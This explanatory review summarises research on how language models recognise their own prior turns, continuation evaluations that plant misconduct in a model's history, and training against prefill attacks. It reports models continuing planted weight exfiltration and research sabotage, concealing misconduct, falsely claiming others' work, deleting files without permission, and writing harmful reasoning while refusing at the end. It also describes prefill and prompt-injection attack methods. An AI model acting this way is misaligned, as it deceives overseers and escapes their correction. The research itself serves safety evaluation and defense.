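These results suggest that a confident tone can lead a model to trust a remembered claim even when it doesn't regard the claim as its own. Software that condenses conversations into memories can accidentally make claims sound more confident. Kwon tested two such products, and both turned a tentative remark about Alice into a plain statement of fact every time. Telling the models to distrust the memory stopped the wrong decisions, but they then refused to decide even when the memory was correct. In a small test, three of the models made the right decision every time when they had access to a reliable staff directory.

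## What inside the model marks text as its own

Researchers can seldom tell from a model's replies which feature of an earlier turn led it to accept or reject that turn, so they study the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes for each token, layer by layer, to predict the next one. They have found four signals that could affect whether a model treats text as its own: the role marker, the style, how surprising the words are, and whether the words match what the model was about to write.

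The model computes all four from the transcript, so none of them is a record of who wrote it. The evidence for them differs. In some models, editing the activations tied to the role marker or to the model's prior plan changes what the model says about who wrote the text. Similar edits show that surprise affects a model's confidence. Researchers have tested style only by changing the text itself.

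### Confidence on the model's own text

*Output entropy* measures how spread out a model's probabilities for the next token are:

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the probability of token v, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is about 0.06 nats if the model gives one token 99% and another 1%, and 1.39 nats if it divides its probability equally among four tokens.

Asvin G. and Lindsey found that chat models are much more confident on their own replies than on other text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages. The two kinds of text differ in author, subject and format, so this comparison can't show that authorship matters.

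In a closer test, the researchers had five chat models from different developers answer the same 20 questions, then measured each model's average entropy on all five sets of answers, placed in the assistant's turn. Each model had the lowest entropy, and so was most confident, on its own answers. If one model's prose were simply more predictable, all five should have been most confident on that model's answers. Llama was still more confident on its own answers when the researchers put the answers in a user message or removed the role markers, but the difference was largest in the assistant's turn.

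Asvin G. and Lindsey write in summary that entropy is three to four times lower on on-policy text than on off-policy text, across model families and sizes. Their own comparison of sizes doesn't support this for the smallest models. Models with around 2 billion parameters were no more confident on their own answers than on those of other models. The gap in confidence grew with size and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion parameters.

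Training matters too. The researchers compared versions of OLMo-3 32B from successive stages of its training:

| Stage | Entropy on the model's own text, compared with other models' text |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | About the same |
| After imitating example replies | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher elsewhere |
| After learning from preferred and rejected replies | Lower in every format |
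| After reinforcement learning | Lower in every format, by a wider margin |

The effect appears before reinforcement learning, so a model can acquire it without training on its own output. One explanation Asvin G. and Lindsey offer is that training on the assistant's turns makes the model more confident in those turns, so its own replies contain fewer surprising tokens, which makes it more confident still.

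They call the effect implicit recognition, which may overstate it. When Llama wrote answers in one of eight personas and then processed them in another, its entropy was higher than when the two personas matched. Entropy was lowest when both were the ordinary assistant. The same model wrote all these answers, so its confidence seems to depend on how closely a text resembles what it would write in its current role. A model could react this way to familiar text without representing anything about who wrote it.

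### How a surprising token affects what follows

The surprise of a token is S = −log P(token), where P is the probability the model gave it beforehand. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats. When a model samples text in the ordinary way, the expected surprise of each token equals the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token. Text from another source contains more tokens to which the model gave low probability.

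To see what surprise does, Asvin G. and Lindsey fixed a context, added a single token, and compared the entropy before it (H) with the entropy after it (H′). Repeating this with tokens from very likely to fairly unlikely, they found a roughly linear relationship:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

The slope a measures how strongly entropy responds to excess surprise, and β is the change after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Suppose, for illustration, that H is 1 nat, a is 0.1 and β is zero. A token with a surprise of 3 nats then raises entropy by 20%, and one with a surprise of 0.5 nats lowers it by 5%.

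The slope was similar for chats and web pages, and for the base model and the chat model. But β was near zero on web pages and strongly negative in chats, so in a chat entropy fell even after a token that was as surprising as expected. However, all the chat measurements came from the start of a reply. The first word of a reply may determine more of what follows than a word in the middle of a web page does, so the chat format may not be the only cause of the difference.

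The researchers also found directions in the model's activations that track surprise. Pushing the activations toward high surprise made the model less confident, raising the entropy of its output, and pushing them toward low surprise lowered the entropy. Pushing them along directions that track entropy itself hardly changed the output.

This is causal evidence about confidence in general. It explains the gap between a model's own answers and other models' answers only partly and less directly, because the researchers did not test whether suppressing the surprise signal closed the gap.

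### A reply that departs from the plan

A chat model often settles on a topic before it writes the first word of its reply. Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled 50 replies to each of eight open requests, one of which was to think of a food. On all eight, the chat model's most common topic came up more often than the base model's did, and the chat model's replies covered fewer topics.

In eight experiments, including the haggis one, the researchers took the opening of a model's reply and placed it after a different request that left the topic open. In all eight, the chat model's entropy over roughly the next 300 tokens was higher than when the same opening followed the original request. The base model showed the reverse pattern. The openings were in the model's own words, so an unfamiliar style can't explain the increase.

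A model might use the same signal when asked whether its reply contains planted words. To test this, the researchers told Llama-3.1-70B there was a 50% chance they had written the start of its reply. It had to answer the question and then give a verdict. They studied five topics on which short planted openings led to a verdict of "prefilled" with probabilities of 0.56 to 0.99.

Attention draws on intermediate results that the model stores for every token. After prefilling a reply with an opening about haggis, the researchers replaced the stored results for the user's open-ended request with those from the request to describe haggis. The visible text stayed the same, but the stored results for the request now matched the reply. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

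The reverse swap made Llama wrongly report that replies it had written freely contained planted text. It worked for all eight topics, but the researchers had to try different moments for the swap, and the earliest worked for only five.

The swaps could change the verdict even after Llama had finished its answer. The model must therefore compare the reply with the request when it is about to give its verdict, instead of relying on a mismatch it detected while writing. When the researchers split the swap's effect into two parts, the part along the directions for surprise and entropy left the verdict unchanged, while the rest reproduced the full effect. In this model, explicit reports and changes in confidence depend on different internal pathways.

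### Disowning an odd word

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey gave the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind. He then inserted an unrelated word as the model's reply, such as "bread" after a sentence that had nothing to do with food, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 typically answered that the word was an accident.

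A model could reach this answer by working out from scratch what it would have said, or by using the activations it had computed before the reply. To distinguish these possibilities, Lindsey used concept injection. He recorded the activations that a word such as "bread" produces, subtracted the average for 100 other words, and added the result to the model's activations while it processed the original sentence, leaving the text of the conversation unchanged.

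When Lindsey injected the matching concept before the planted word, Opus 4.1 became less likely to apologize and often accepted the word as intentional. Lindsey also injected an unrelated concept as a control, to check that the effect depended on the match and not just on the disturbance from the injection. Injecting the matching concept after the planted word, during the question about it, did not have a similar effect. Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words and charted the apology rates without giving percentages. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest reductions, and many other Claude models showed smaller ones.

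The timing is good evidence that the model uses something from before the reply, but weaker evidence that this is an intention. The injected concept might instead make the sentence seem to be about bread, which would make "bread" a sensible reply. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

After accepting "bread", Opus 4.1 also invented an explanation for why the sentence had brought bread to mind, then backed away from it. A model's answer about whether it meant to say something can depend on its internal state even when the reasons it gives are made up.

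### Noticing that something is wrong without knowing what

In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models reported an injection far more often than they named the injected concept correctly. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6–53.9% of trials and named the right concept in 1.3–13.9%. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, accounting for 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's.

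Lederman and Mahowald found no relationship between the models' wrong guesses and the injected concept, though partial access to the concept should have produced one. They conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but not what it was, and then guess.

In one test, the researchers replaced the assistant's usual "Ok.", which acknowledges the instructions before the trial begins, with the name of the concept they were about to inject. Without an injection, this reply never led either model to report an injected thought. With an injection, it helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. In Qwen, the largest increases were from 6.1% to 23.8% for correct naming and from 22.7% to 34.1% for detection. The models seem to have detected a disturbance internally and then used the visible text to explain it.

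Even the evidence for detection is limited. At many layers, injecting a concept made Qwen just as likely to claim that another model had received an injection as to claim that it had received one itself. At one setting where its claims about itself were more distinctive, it still said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. Some of the positive reports must therefore come from a tendency to say yes to such questions.

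These results don't contradict Lindsey's experiment with planted words. Content did matter there, since the effect required the injected concept to match the word, but the model could see the word and only had to judge whether it fitted, without naming anything hidden. Lindsey also found that the two tasks were most sensitive to different layers of Opus 4.1, which suggests that they use different mechanisms. A model may therefore be right that a planted turn is not its own but wrong about how it could tell. In one transcript published by Asvin G. and Lindsey, Llama correctly reports planted text and explains that the first sentence seems too poetic, although their other tests suggest that a mismatch of topic can determine the model's answer.

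### When style and role markers disagree

In ordinary conversations, users ask questions and reasoning sections sound like reasoning, so the effects of style and role markers are hard to separate. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* separates them by placing each passage of web text under five different markers, for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. It then trains a *role probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the marker from the model's activations. Because the words are identical under all five markers, the probe can learn only how the markers affect the activations.

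The researchers applied the probe for gpt-oss-20b to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, the average probability the probe assigned to text being reasoning was 85% for the model's reasoning, 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's replies. When they removed all the markers, the probability for the model's reasoning was still 83%. When they put the whole conversation under the user's marker, it was 85%, and the probe assigned only a 2% probability to the reasoning having come from the user.

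A larger test covered 200 real conversations and four open-weight models. When text written by users appeared under the tool marker, it still registered as the user's with an average probability of 76–88%. The probability that it was the tool's never exceeded 20%.

These comparisons show that the marker has little influence when the style suggests a different source. To show that style itself has an effect, the researchers paraphrased imitations of model reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic phrasing. The average probability of reasoning fell from 79% to 29%, and the models became much less likely to act on the text. The paraphrasing may also have changed other things, such as how persuasive the text was.

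The more strongly the probes registered a piece of text as coming from a particular role, the more often the models treated it as having that role's authority. The experiments show that style affects both the probe's reading and the model's behavior. Because the researchers did not edit the activations directly, however, the experiments don't establish that what the probe measures causes the behavior. The results also concern the style of a role, so they don't show that a model can tell its own replies from those of another assistant.

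### A separate representation for the assistant's messages

Li and colleagues looked inside 25 open-weight models to find out why only some of them say that they wrote the text under the assistant's marker. Their texts were neutral descriptions with no "I" or "you" and no instructions, so style gave no clue to the speaker. The researchers compared the activations that the same text produced as an assistant, user and system message. Writing D for the distance between two sets of activations, they calculated

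R = D(user, system) / [ ( D(assistant, user) + D(assistant, system) ) / 2 ]

If the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 10 units from each, R is 0.2. A low R means that the assistant version is much farther from the other two than they are from each other. Li and colleagues calculated the same ratio for the other roles. They say that a model has a *self-index* if, in at least one layer beyond the first third, the assistant's ratio is the lowest for at least 80% of the texts.

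Thirteen of the 25 models had a self-index, including all seven that recognized messages under the assistant's marker as their own. If the two properties were unrelated, the chance of all seven having one would be about 0.4%. The other six models with a self-index did not use it to answer the question about who wrote the message.

To test for a causal link, the researchers found the eight directions at each layer along which the assistant and user versions differed most, then copied the values along these directions from one version to the other. When they gave the assistant's message the user's values, models claimed it as their own less often, at most 7% of the time. The table shows the results of giving a user message the assistant's values. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

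| Model | Claims assistant message | Claims user message | Claims user message after installation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 80% | 4% | 53% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 97% | 0% | 69% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 0% | 51% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% | 9% | 49% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% | 5% | 25% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 3% |

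Equivalent edits along random directions changed the rates by at most 15 percentage points. The models still correctly answered at least 93% of questions about the message's content and simple multiplication, so the edits had not damaged their general ability to read or calculate.

The self-index can affect behavior as well as answers about authorship. In a guessing game, one message announces that its writer has chosen a secret number. The model should wait for a guess if it wrote the message, and make a guess if the user did. Installing the index in the user's announcement increased the share of games in which gpt-oss-20b acted as the player with the secret number by 56 or 72 percentage points, depending on the wording of the rules. For Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, the increase was only 5 or 25 points, and removing the index from the model's own announcement did not change its role. Two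 of the other models could not play the game properly even without edits.

Like the claims of authorship, the self-index follows the role that the transcript assigns, whoever wrote the text.

### Models without a self-index

The twelve models without a self-index include Gemma-4-31B, Seed-OSS-36B and Qwen3.6-27B. In these models, the assistant's version of a message differs from the user and system versions no more than those two differ from each other. Reasoning before answering doesn't make up for this. Eight of the twelve can do it, and none of those eight claimed more than 8% of the assistant's messages as its own.

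Li and colleagues found no relationship between the self-index and scores on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, and only a partial relationship between the index and total model size. Qwen3.8-27B has the index, but Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, which share its architecture, do not. The researchers conjecture that the index develops when models learn to act as agents and need to keep their own records apart from outside material.

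Another possible explanation is formatting. The chat template for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning section before an earlier assistant message, while the templates for the two older models add nothing. When the researchers removed this section and ran the model without reasoning, the assistant's message was distinct at only 9 of the 64 layers, rather than all 64, and the model's probability of claiming the message as its own fell from 79% to 10%. With reasoning enabled, the model still claimed 63% of the messages.

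All seven models that recognized the assistant's messages have templates that add some formatting of this kind. The added tokens can't be the whole explanation, because installing the index in a user message, which lacks them, still makes the model claim the message as its own. Hiding the tokens from gpt-oss-20b also reduced its claims only from 77% to 61%. But the tokens may be an important cue from which some models build the index.

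Whether a model has a self-index can also depend on the conversation. In the main test, the assistant's message came first, which is unusual. When the message instead followed a user's request, Gemma-4-31B did have a self-index just before it began its answer, and it recognized the message as its own. Its template adds no special formatting to earlier assistant messages, so a model can recognize them without such formatting.

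### Comparing the four signals

The strength of the evidence for a signal depends on whether it is meant to explain a model's confidence, its internal representation of the speaker, or its answer when asked who wrote the text.

| Signal | Causal evidence | Correlational or untested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position under a role marker | Editing the self-index changes claims of authorship in six models | Why some models develop the index and others don't |
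| Style | Paraphrasing changes the probe's reading and the model's behavior | Whether the representation that the probe reads causes the behavior |
| Surprise | Editing its representation changes output entropy | How much of the gap between own and other text it explains |
| Prior intention | Changing stored activations changes whether models disown planted words | Whether it affects how far they follow those words |

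The results for role markers and style seem to conflict. Li and colleagues found that the marker can determine who a model says wrote a text, while the role probes suggest that models largely ignore it. The difference is probably due to the texts used, since a neutral description gives the model few cues besides the marker, whereas obvious reasoning or a typical user question provides a strong competing cue. Both studies included gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, so the same model can show both effects. Putting distinctively styled text under the assistant's marker and asking these models who wrote it would show which cue has more influence.

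The role marker makes a planted turn look genuine. The turn's style could expose it or help disguise it, depending on how closely it matches the model's own. Surprise and prior intention are more useful for detection because they reveal a mismatch between the text and what the model would have written.

In preference tests by Wang and colleagues, spotting planted text was almost unrelated to resisting it. Separate routes for confidence and explicit reports may help explain this result, though that is speculative.

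The evidence for prior intention comes from single words and short openings that took the reply to an unexpected topic. A long planted turn on the topic the model would have chosen might not conflict with its plan. The model could then detect the turn only from its style or less predictable word choices, and researchers have not yet shown that either signal leads a model to disown a turn.

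## Safety evaluations that begin from a planted history

Safety evaluators want to know what a model does after it starts to sabotage its developer's research or copy itself to an outside server, but current models rarely start doing either. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) gave four models from Anthropic and OpenAI opportunities to sabotage AI safety research and found no clear attempts. An automated grader flagged some runs, but every flagged run that people reviewed was a false alarm.

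In a *continuation evaluation*, evaluators plant the start of some misconduct in a model's history and record whether the model continues it. Whether the result is evidence about the model's own misconduct depends on how the model treats the planted history.

### Starting and continuing

In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a published account of how it tested the model, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 was much more willing to continue an unauthorized action than to start one. In one scenario, the system prompt told Opus 4 that it had already copied its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a rented server without permission. A file held notes on its supposed progress, and the user's message was "Continue." Opus 4 read the notes and followed them without questioning whether it should.

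Opus 4 generally continued an attempt to exfiltrate its weights when the planted history made it appear to have already started one. Getting it to start one was much harder, and usually required both a plan to retrain it in an extremely harmful way and an outside organization ready to receive the weights safely.

Anthropic interpreted the continuations as too much deference to the user, who in these cases is "a past instance of itself". But the example contained no earlier assistant turns, only a system prompt that described a history and told the model to continue. Following that prompt would be enough to explain the result, and Anthropic itself links the behavior to Opus 4's wider tendency to follow harmful system prompts.

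### Misconduct in the assistant's turns

Wang and colleagues put the misconduct in the assistant's turns instead. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write 500 transcripts in which AI agents stole model weights, sabotaged research or accessed data without authorization, and refined each one until Claude Sonnet 4 judged it realistic. They then cut each transcript just before a later act of misconduct and had the tested model write the next message. Sonnet 4 judged whether that message continued the misconduct and whether it acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong. Kirk, Souly and colleagues later developed a similar test in *Evaluating Whether AI Models Would Sabotage AI Safety Research* (2026).

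Newer models stopped more often. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Size mattered less than release date. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is larger than Haiku 4.5 but slightly older, avoided continuing in only about 76% of cases.

Most models stopped without mentioning the earlier misconduct. Claude Opus 4.5 called it out in about 48% of cases, Haiku 4.5 in 38% and Sonnet 4.5 in 17%, while most models did so in fewer than 10%. An agent that returns to its task without disclosing the misconduct leaves the user unaware of it.

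Wang and colleagues list four possible reasons for the newer models' better results. The models may have become more inclined to return to good behavior, which is what the test is meant to measure. They may also have become better at recognizing misconduct, spotting planted text, or realizing that they are being tested. Either of the last two could make a model look safer than it is.

### Results for Claude Mythos Preview

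Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that outside testers had the model take over work whose record already contained small actions that compromised AI safety research. An early version of the model actively continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The testers found no sabotage by Mythos Preview when they planted nothing, so testing only that way would have missed this weakness.

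When Mythos Preview did continue, its output didn't match its reasoning in 65% of cases, a mismatch the testers took as a sign of concealment. The figures were 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6, but these models continued less often, so their figures are probably based on fewer cases. Anthropic called Mythos Preview's susceptibility disappointing but considered it a fairly narrow weakness.

The testers caution that a model would have to start sabotaging research before it could reach such a situation in real use. They also checked whether the models could recognize a test. Mythos Preview mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2.2% of continuation runs, but when asked directly, it could tell real deployment records from ones made with the evaluation's method 74% of the time. The published findings don't include how often the models took the planted history for someone else's work,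 which is a separate question because a history can seem staged and still look like the model's own writing.

### Why stopping is hard to interpret

An evaluator wants to know how often a model would stop after starting misconduct itself. The test measures how often it stops after misconduct that someone else wrote. These rates can differ if the model sometimes treats the planted history as another party's:

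P(stop) = P(own) · P(stop | own) + P(other) · P(stop | other)

Here "own" means the model treats the history as its own, and "other" means it doesn't. Suppose a model treats 88% of the histories as someone else's and always stops in those cases, but stops only half the time when it accepts the history as its own. The evaluator would report a stopping rate of 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 0.5, or 94%, although the model continues half of the misconduct it takes to be its own.

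The 88% in the example is real, but the other numbers are invented. After each continuation, Wang and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 whether it had generated the earlier messages or someone had inserted them. For 88% of the planted histories, the model answered that it had not generated the messages.

The researchers had no genuine misconduct by Opus 4.5 to test, so its *false positive rate*, the share of genuine turns it would wrongly call planted, is unknown. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of planted cases caught and the share of genuine cases correctly accepted. Opus 4.5's would be 94% if it never disowned its own misconduct, but 50%, no better than chance, if it also disowned 88% of its own misconduct. The result is therefore consistent with either a model that recognizes planted text well or one that denies responsibility for anything bad.

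The question may also have raised the figure. It mentioned a prefill attack and was asked after the model had responded, so a model that had just condemned the earlier actions had a reason to disown them. If the 48% and 88% figures for Opus 4.5 cover the same transcripts, the model did both in at least 36% of them, which means it often condemned the actions without accepting them as its own.

Wang and colleagues argue that a misaligned model would find it hard to pass their test consistently. The model would have to distinguish planted misconduct from its own, reliably object to the planted kind, and never object to its own by mistake. This defense is reasonable while models are poor at recognizing planted text, but it weakens as they get better at it.

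### Stopping because of the content

A model may stop because the misconduct conflicts with its trained character, whoever seems to have committed it. In that case P(stop | own) and P(stop | other) would be about equal, and it wouldn't matter whether the model recognized the history as planted.

Wang and colleagues ran a version of their preference test with 331 questions about ethics and about AI misconduct such as power-seeking. Opus 4.5 moved away from planted reasoning in 86.8% of cases, compared with about 49% on trivial questions. Yet its balanced accuracy at spotting the planted reasoning fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. When it objected explicitly, it blamed the question or described the earlier answer as its own mistake. It almost never said that someone else had written the text.

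Objectionable content can therefore be enough to change what a model does next. But these were short answers to single questions, and a long record of an agent's actions gives a model more chances to notice that it did not write the record. An evaluator could test whether content also explains the change in long records by presenting the same misconduct as the work of another agent whose task the model is taking over. If the model stopped as often as it did when the misconduct was presented as its own, the content would probably be the reason.

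Even then, the result would be least reassuring for the models that evaluators worry about most. A model willing to sabotage research might stop only in tests if it could recognize planted text. Its stopping rate would then be high, like that of a model whose character rules out sabotage and that stops whether or not it recognizes the text.

### Harmless transcripts as a control

Real examples of model misconduct are scarce, but researchers can easily collect a model's harmless work. Wang and colleagues had six models fix bugs from SWE-bench, carry out other agent tasks and hold everyday chats. They ran the other agent tasks and the chats with Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which another model plays the user. They then asked each model whether it had written the assistant turns in its own transcripts and in those of other models.

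The table gives balanced accuracy for three of the models. The plain question asked only whether the model had generated the messages or someone had inserted them. The detailed question also explained how prefill attacks work and listed signs to look for.

| Model | Question | SWE-bench | Other agent tasks | Chats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Plain | 80.0% | 50.0% | 52.3% |
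| Claude Opus 4.5 | Detailed | 76.7% | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Plain | 54.3% | 49.3% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Detailed | 86.3% | 63.2% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Plain | 41.0% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Detailed | 58.2% | 77.7% | 72.9% |

Opus 4.5 did well on SWE-bench transcripts but was near chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 did the opposite. If the models had a general ability to recognize their own text, we wouldn't expect the type of transcript to matter so much. The wording of the question also mattered, and almost every model was near chance when it didn't mention insertion. The scores for Claude models leave out transcripts written by other Claude models, so they don't measure whether Opus 4.5 can tell its own work from Sonnet 4.5's.

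The other agent tasks come closest to the missing control because they are harmless counterparts of the tasks in the continuation evaluation. Opus 4.5 scored exactly 50% on them with the plain question, so the 88% is unlikely to reflect recognition of authorship alone. The misconduct itself or the mention of a prefill attack probably contributed, although the 73.2% for the detailed question suggests that some recognition is possible.

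### Success bias and hidden tags

Some models were more likely to claim successful SWE-bench work than failed work, whether or not they had done it. Wang and colleagues call this *success bias* and found it mainly in Gemini and GPT-5.2. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a transcript in which Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a bug and passed the tests. Gemini claimed the work as its own and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

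A model with a success bias can appear to recognize its own transcripts. Suppose a model fixes 70% of the faults it attempts, other models fix 40%, and the model claims every successful transcript and disowns every failed one. It would correctly claim 70% of its own transcripts and correctly disown 60% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 65%, even though it considered only whether each attempt succeeded.

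Formatting can also reveal a message's source. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, stored an identifier from OpenAI's servers with each of GPT-5.2's messages. When the researchers reloaded those messages and sent them to certain other models, Inspect added the identifier to the text as a coded tag. The tested model received the tag, but the transcript displayed to researchers didn't show it. Opus 4.5 correctly denied writing one of these messages, and gave as one reason that it would not insert hidden tracking data into its replies.

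Leaving the tags in raised Opus 4.5's attribution rate on chats from 10% to 34%. On SWE-bench the rate fell from 51% to 43%, a difference of only four transcripts out of 47, and on the other agent tasks it hardly changed. Because the effect varies so much between tasks, it is difficult to correct for afterward.

Opus 4.6 denied writing almost all SWE-bench transcripts, including most of the successful ones it had written itself. In a test with only planted histories, this would look like nearly perfect detection. It also complicates the comparison with Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had the lowest continuation rate of the models tested, but part of that advantage might come from treating most agent histories as written by someone else, rather than from better conduct. The weak link between spotting and resisting planted text in the preference tests counts against this explanation.

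### What evaluators should report

Wang and colleagues recommend reporting detection and resistance separately. A continuation evaluation would then report both the share of histories the model disowned and the share in which it stopped. The stopping rate among the histories it accepted would be even more useful, because the overall rate can hide a problem. In the worked example, the model stopped in 94% of all histories but only 50% of those it accepted. Evaluators could also ask about authorship in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the model's response doesn't influence its answer, and they should word the question in more than one way.

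A disavowal rate means little without a false positive rate, which is how often the model disavows transcripts it did write. The simplest controls are the model's own harmless transcripts on the same tasks. These should include failed attempts as well as successful ones, because otherwise a model that tends to claim successes and disavow failures could appear to recognize its own transcripts.

To test for reckless behavior, Anthropic used real internal coding sessions in which Opus 4.6 or a version of Mythos Preview had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each session just before that action and had both models choose what to do next. Mythos Preview was less destructive in both sets of sessions, but the size of its advantage depended heavily on which model the sessions came from. Using only one model's sessions would not have revealed this difference.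 The method doesn't test continuation directly, because each session ends before the destructive action. It also favors a new model that makes its mistakes in different situations.

Evaluators need to inspect the raw requests sent to the model and remove any identifiers or other formatting artifacts that distinguish planted messages from genuine ones. They can also make planted text harder to recognize by matching the model's style. Opus 4.5's detection of planted reasoning on the preference questions fell from 34% to 6% when the writer of the planted text had five of the model's own answers to imitate. Its resistance also fell, but by less. A developer that improves its planted histories between two models should therefore retest the older model with the improved histories. Otherwise, the newer model may look worse only because its test was more convincing.

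## Training models to discount words they did not write

Developers might want three things from a model that receives planted text. *Recovery* means abandoning a bad course of action, whoever started it. A model that stops halfway through writing dangerous instructions has recovered, even if it believes it wrote the first half. *Reporting* means saying, when asked, that earlier assistant text came from someone else. *Discounting* means giving text less influence because someone else wrote it.

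To distinguish recovery from discounting, researchers would have to compare how often a model follows its own text with how often it follows equivalent planted text. Suppose both rates start at 60%. If training lowers both to 5%, the model recovers well but doesn't discount. If training lowers only the rate for planted text, the model discounts. Researchers have trained models to recover and to report, but have done much less work on discounting.

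### Practice at stopping partway

To make safety training reach past the first few tokens of a reply, Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples that each combined a harmful instruction x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the instruction and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and trained it to write the refusal next. The loss, averaged over examples, was

L = −α · log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) − (1 − α) · log P(y′ | x′)

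The second term covers harmless instructions x′ with the original model's own answers y′, to keep ordinary behavior from drifting. The researchers set α to 0.2. They set k to zero in half the examples, which gives an ordinary refusal, and drew it at random from 1 to 100 in the rest. Those with a nonzero k read oddly because the refusal interrupts a harmful sentence with no transition.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
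| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 planted tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 planted tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 planted tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 planted tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text added to the request | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little general quality. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on a standard test fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The attack in the last row changes how the software picks tokens until the model writes a bad opening itself, with no planted text. The improvement on this attack suggests that the model also learned to stop after its own bad openings, although the ordinary refusals in the training data may have helped. The loss does not depend on who wrote the opening, so we should expect this method to teach the model to recover from bad openings rather than to discount words it did not write.

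The planted openings in these tests were shorter than the longest ones in training, and the model was a small one from 2023. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports that planted openings succeeded only 0.8% of the time after the same kind of training, but again on Llama-2-7B-Chat. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) planted up to 500 tokens of harmful text in a range of models and found that existing safety training failed at such depths. Its own defense looks for signs of harm in the model's activations, so it too responds to harm rather than to who wrote the text. With this defense, the models refused nearly 100% of the attacks and almost no harmless requests.

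### Planted reasoning as training material

Later researchers applied the idea to models that reason before they answer. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) introduced RECAP, which plants bad reasoning during reinforcement learning. For harmful requests, the planted reasoning comes from a model that tends to help, and for harmless ones, from an overcautious model that tends to refuse. The model being trained has to finish the reasoning and answer, and it receives a high reward only if it overrides the planted part.

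RECAP improves on the 2024 recipe by planting errors in both directions. If every bad opening in training leads to a refusal, a model may simply learn to refuse when something looks wrong. RECAP also trains the model to abandon a planted refusal when the request is harmless.

RECAP rewards only the final answer, so a model could write dangerous material in its reasoning, refuse at the end and still receive the full reward. Struppek and colleagues found reasoning models that behaved this way. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses RECAP's planted reasoning in half of its training data and adds a reward for the reasoning itself. Its tests use planted reasoning generated by the same procedure as in training, so a good score would be little evidence of how the model handles other kinds of planted text.

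That matters because attackers can tailor the openings to a particular model, and Struppek and colleagues had more success against the more robust models when they did this. They tested released models and didn't compare the same model with and without recovery training, so their results don't show whether developers had neglected that training or whether it had failed.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* tests planted openings before and after applying a defense designed for jailbreaks in the user's message. Their average success rate on five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but on Llama3-8B it was still 83.5–87.5% with the defense. The paper concludes that some models may need training specifically on planted openings.

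### Training a model to report planted answers

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, trained nine open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to report planted openings. Each model answered harmful requests twice, once freely and once after an opening that agreed to help. The researchers then asked Lindsey's question, whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. They wanted models to claim the free answers and disown the others, and measured success by the *recognition gap*:

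Δ = P(claim | free answer) − P(claim | planted opening)

Balanced accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2, so a gap of zero is chance and a gap of 67 points corresponds to 83.5%.

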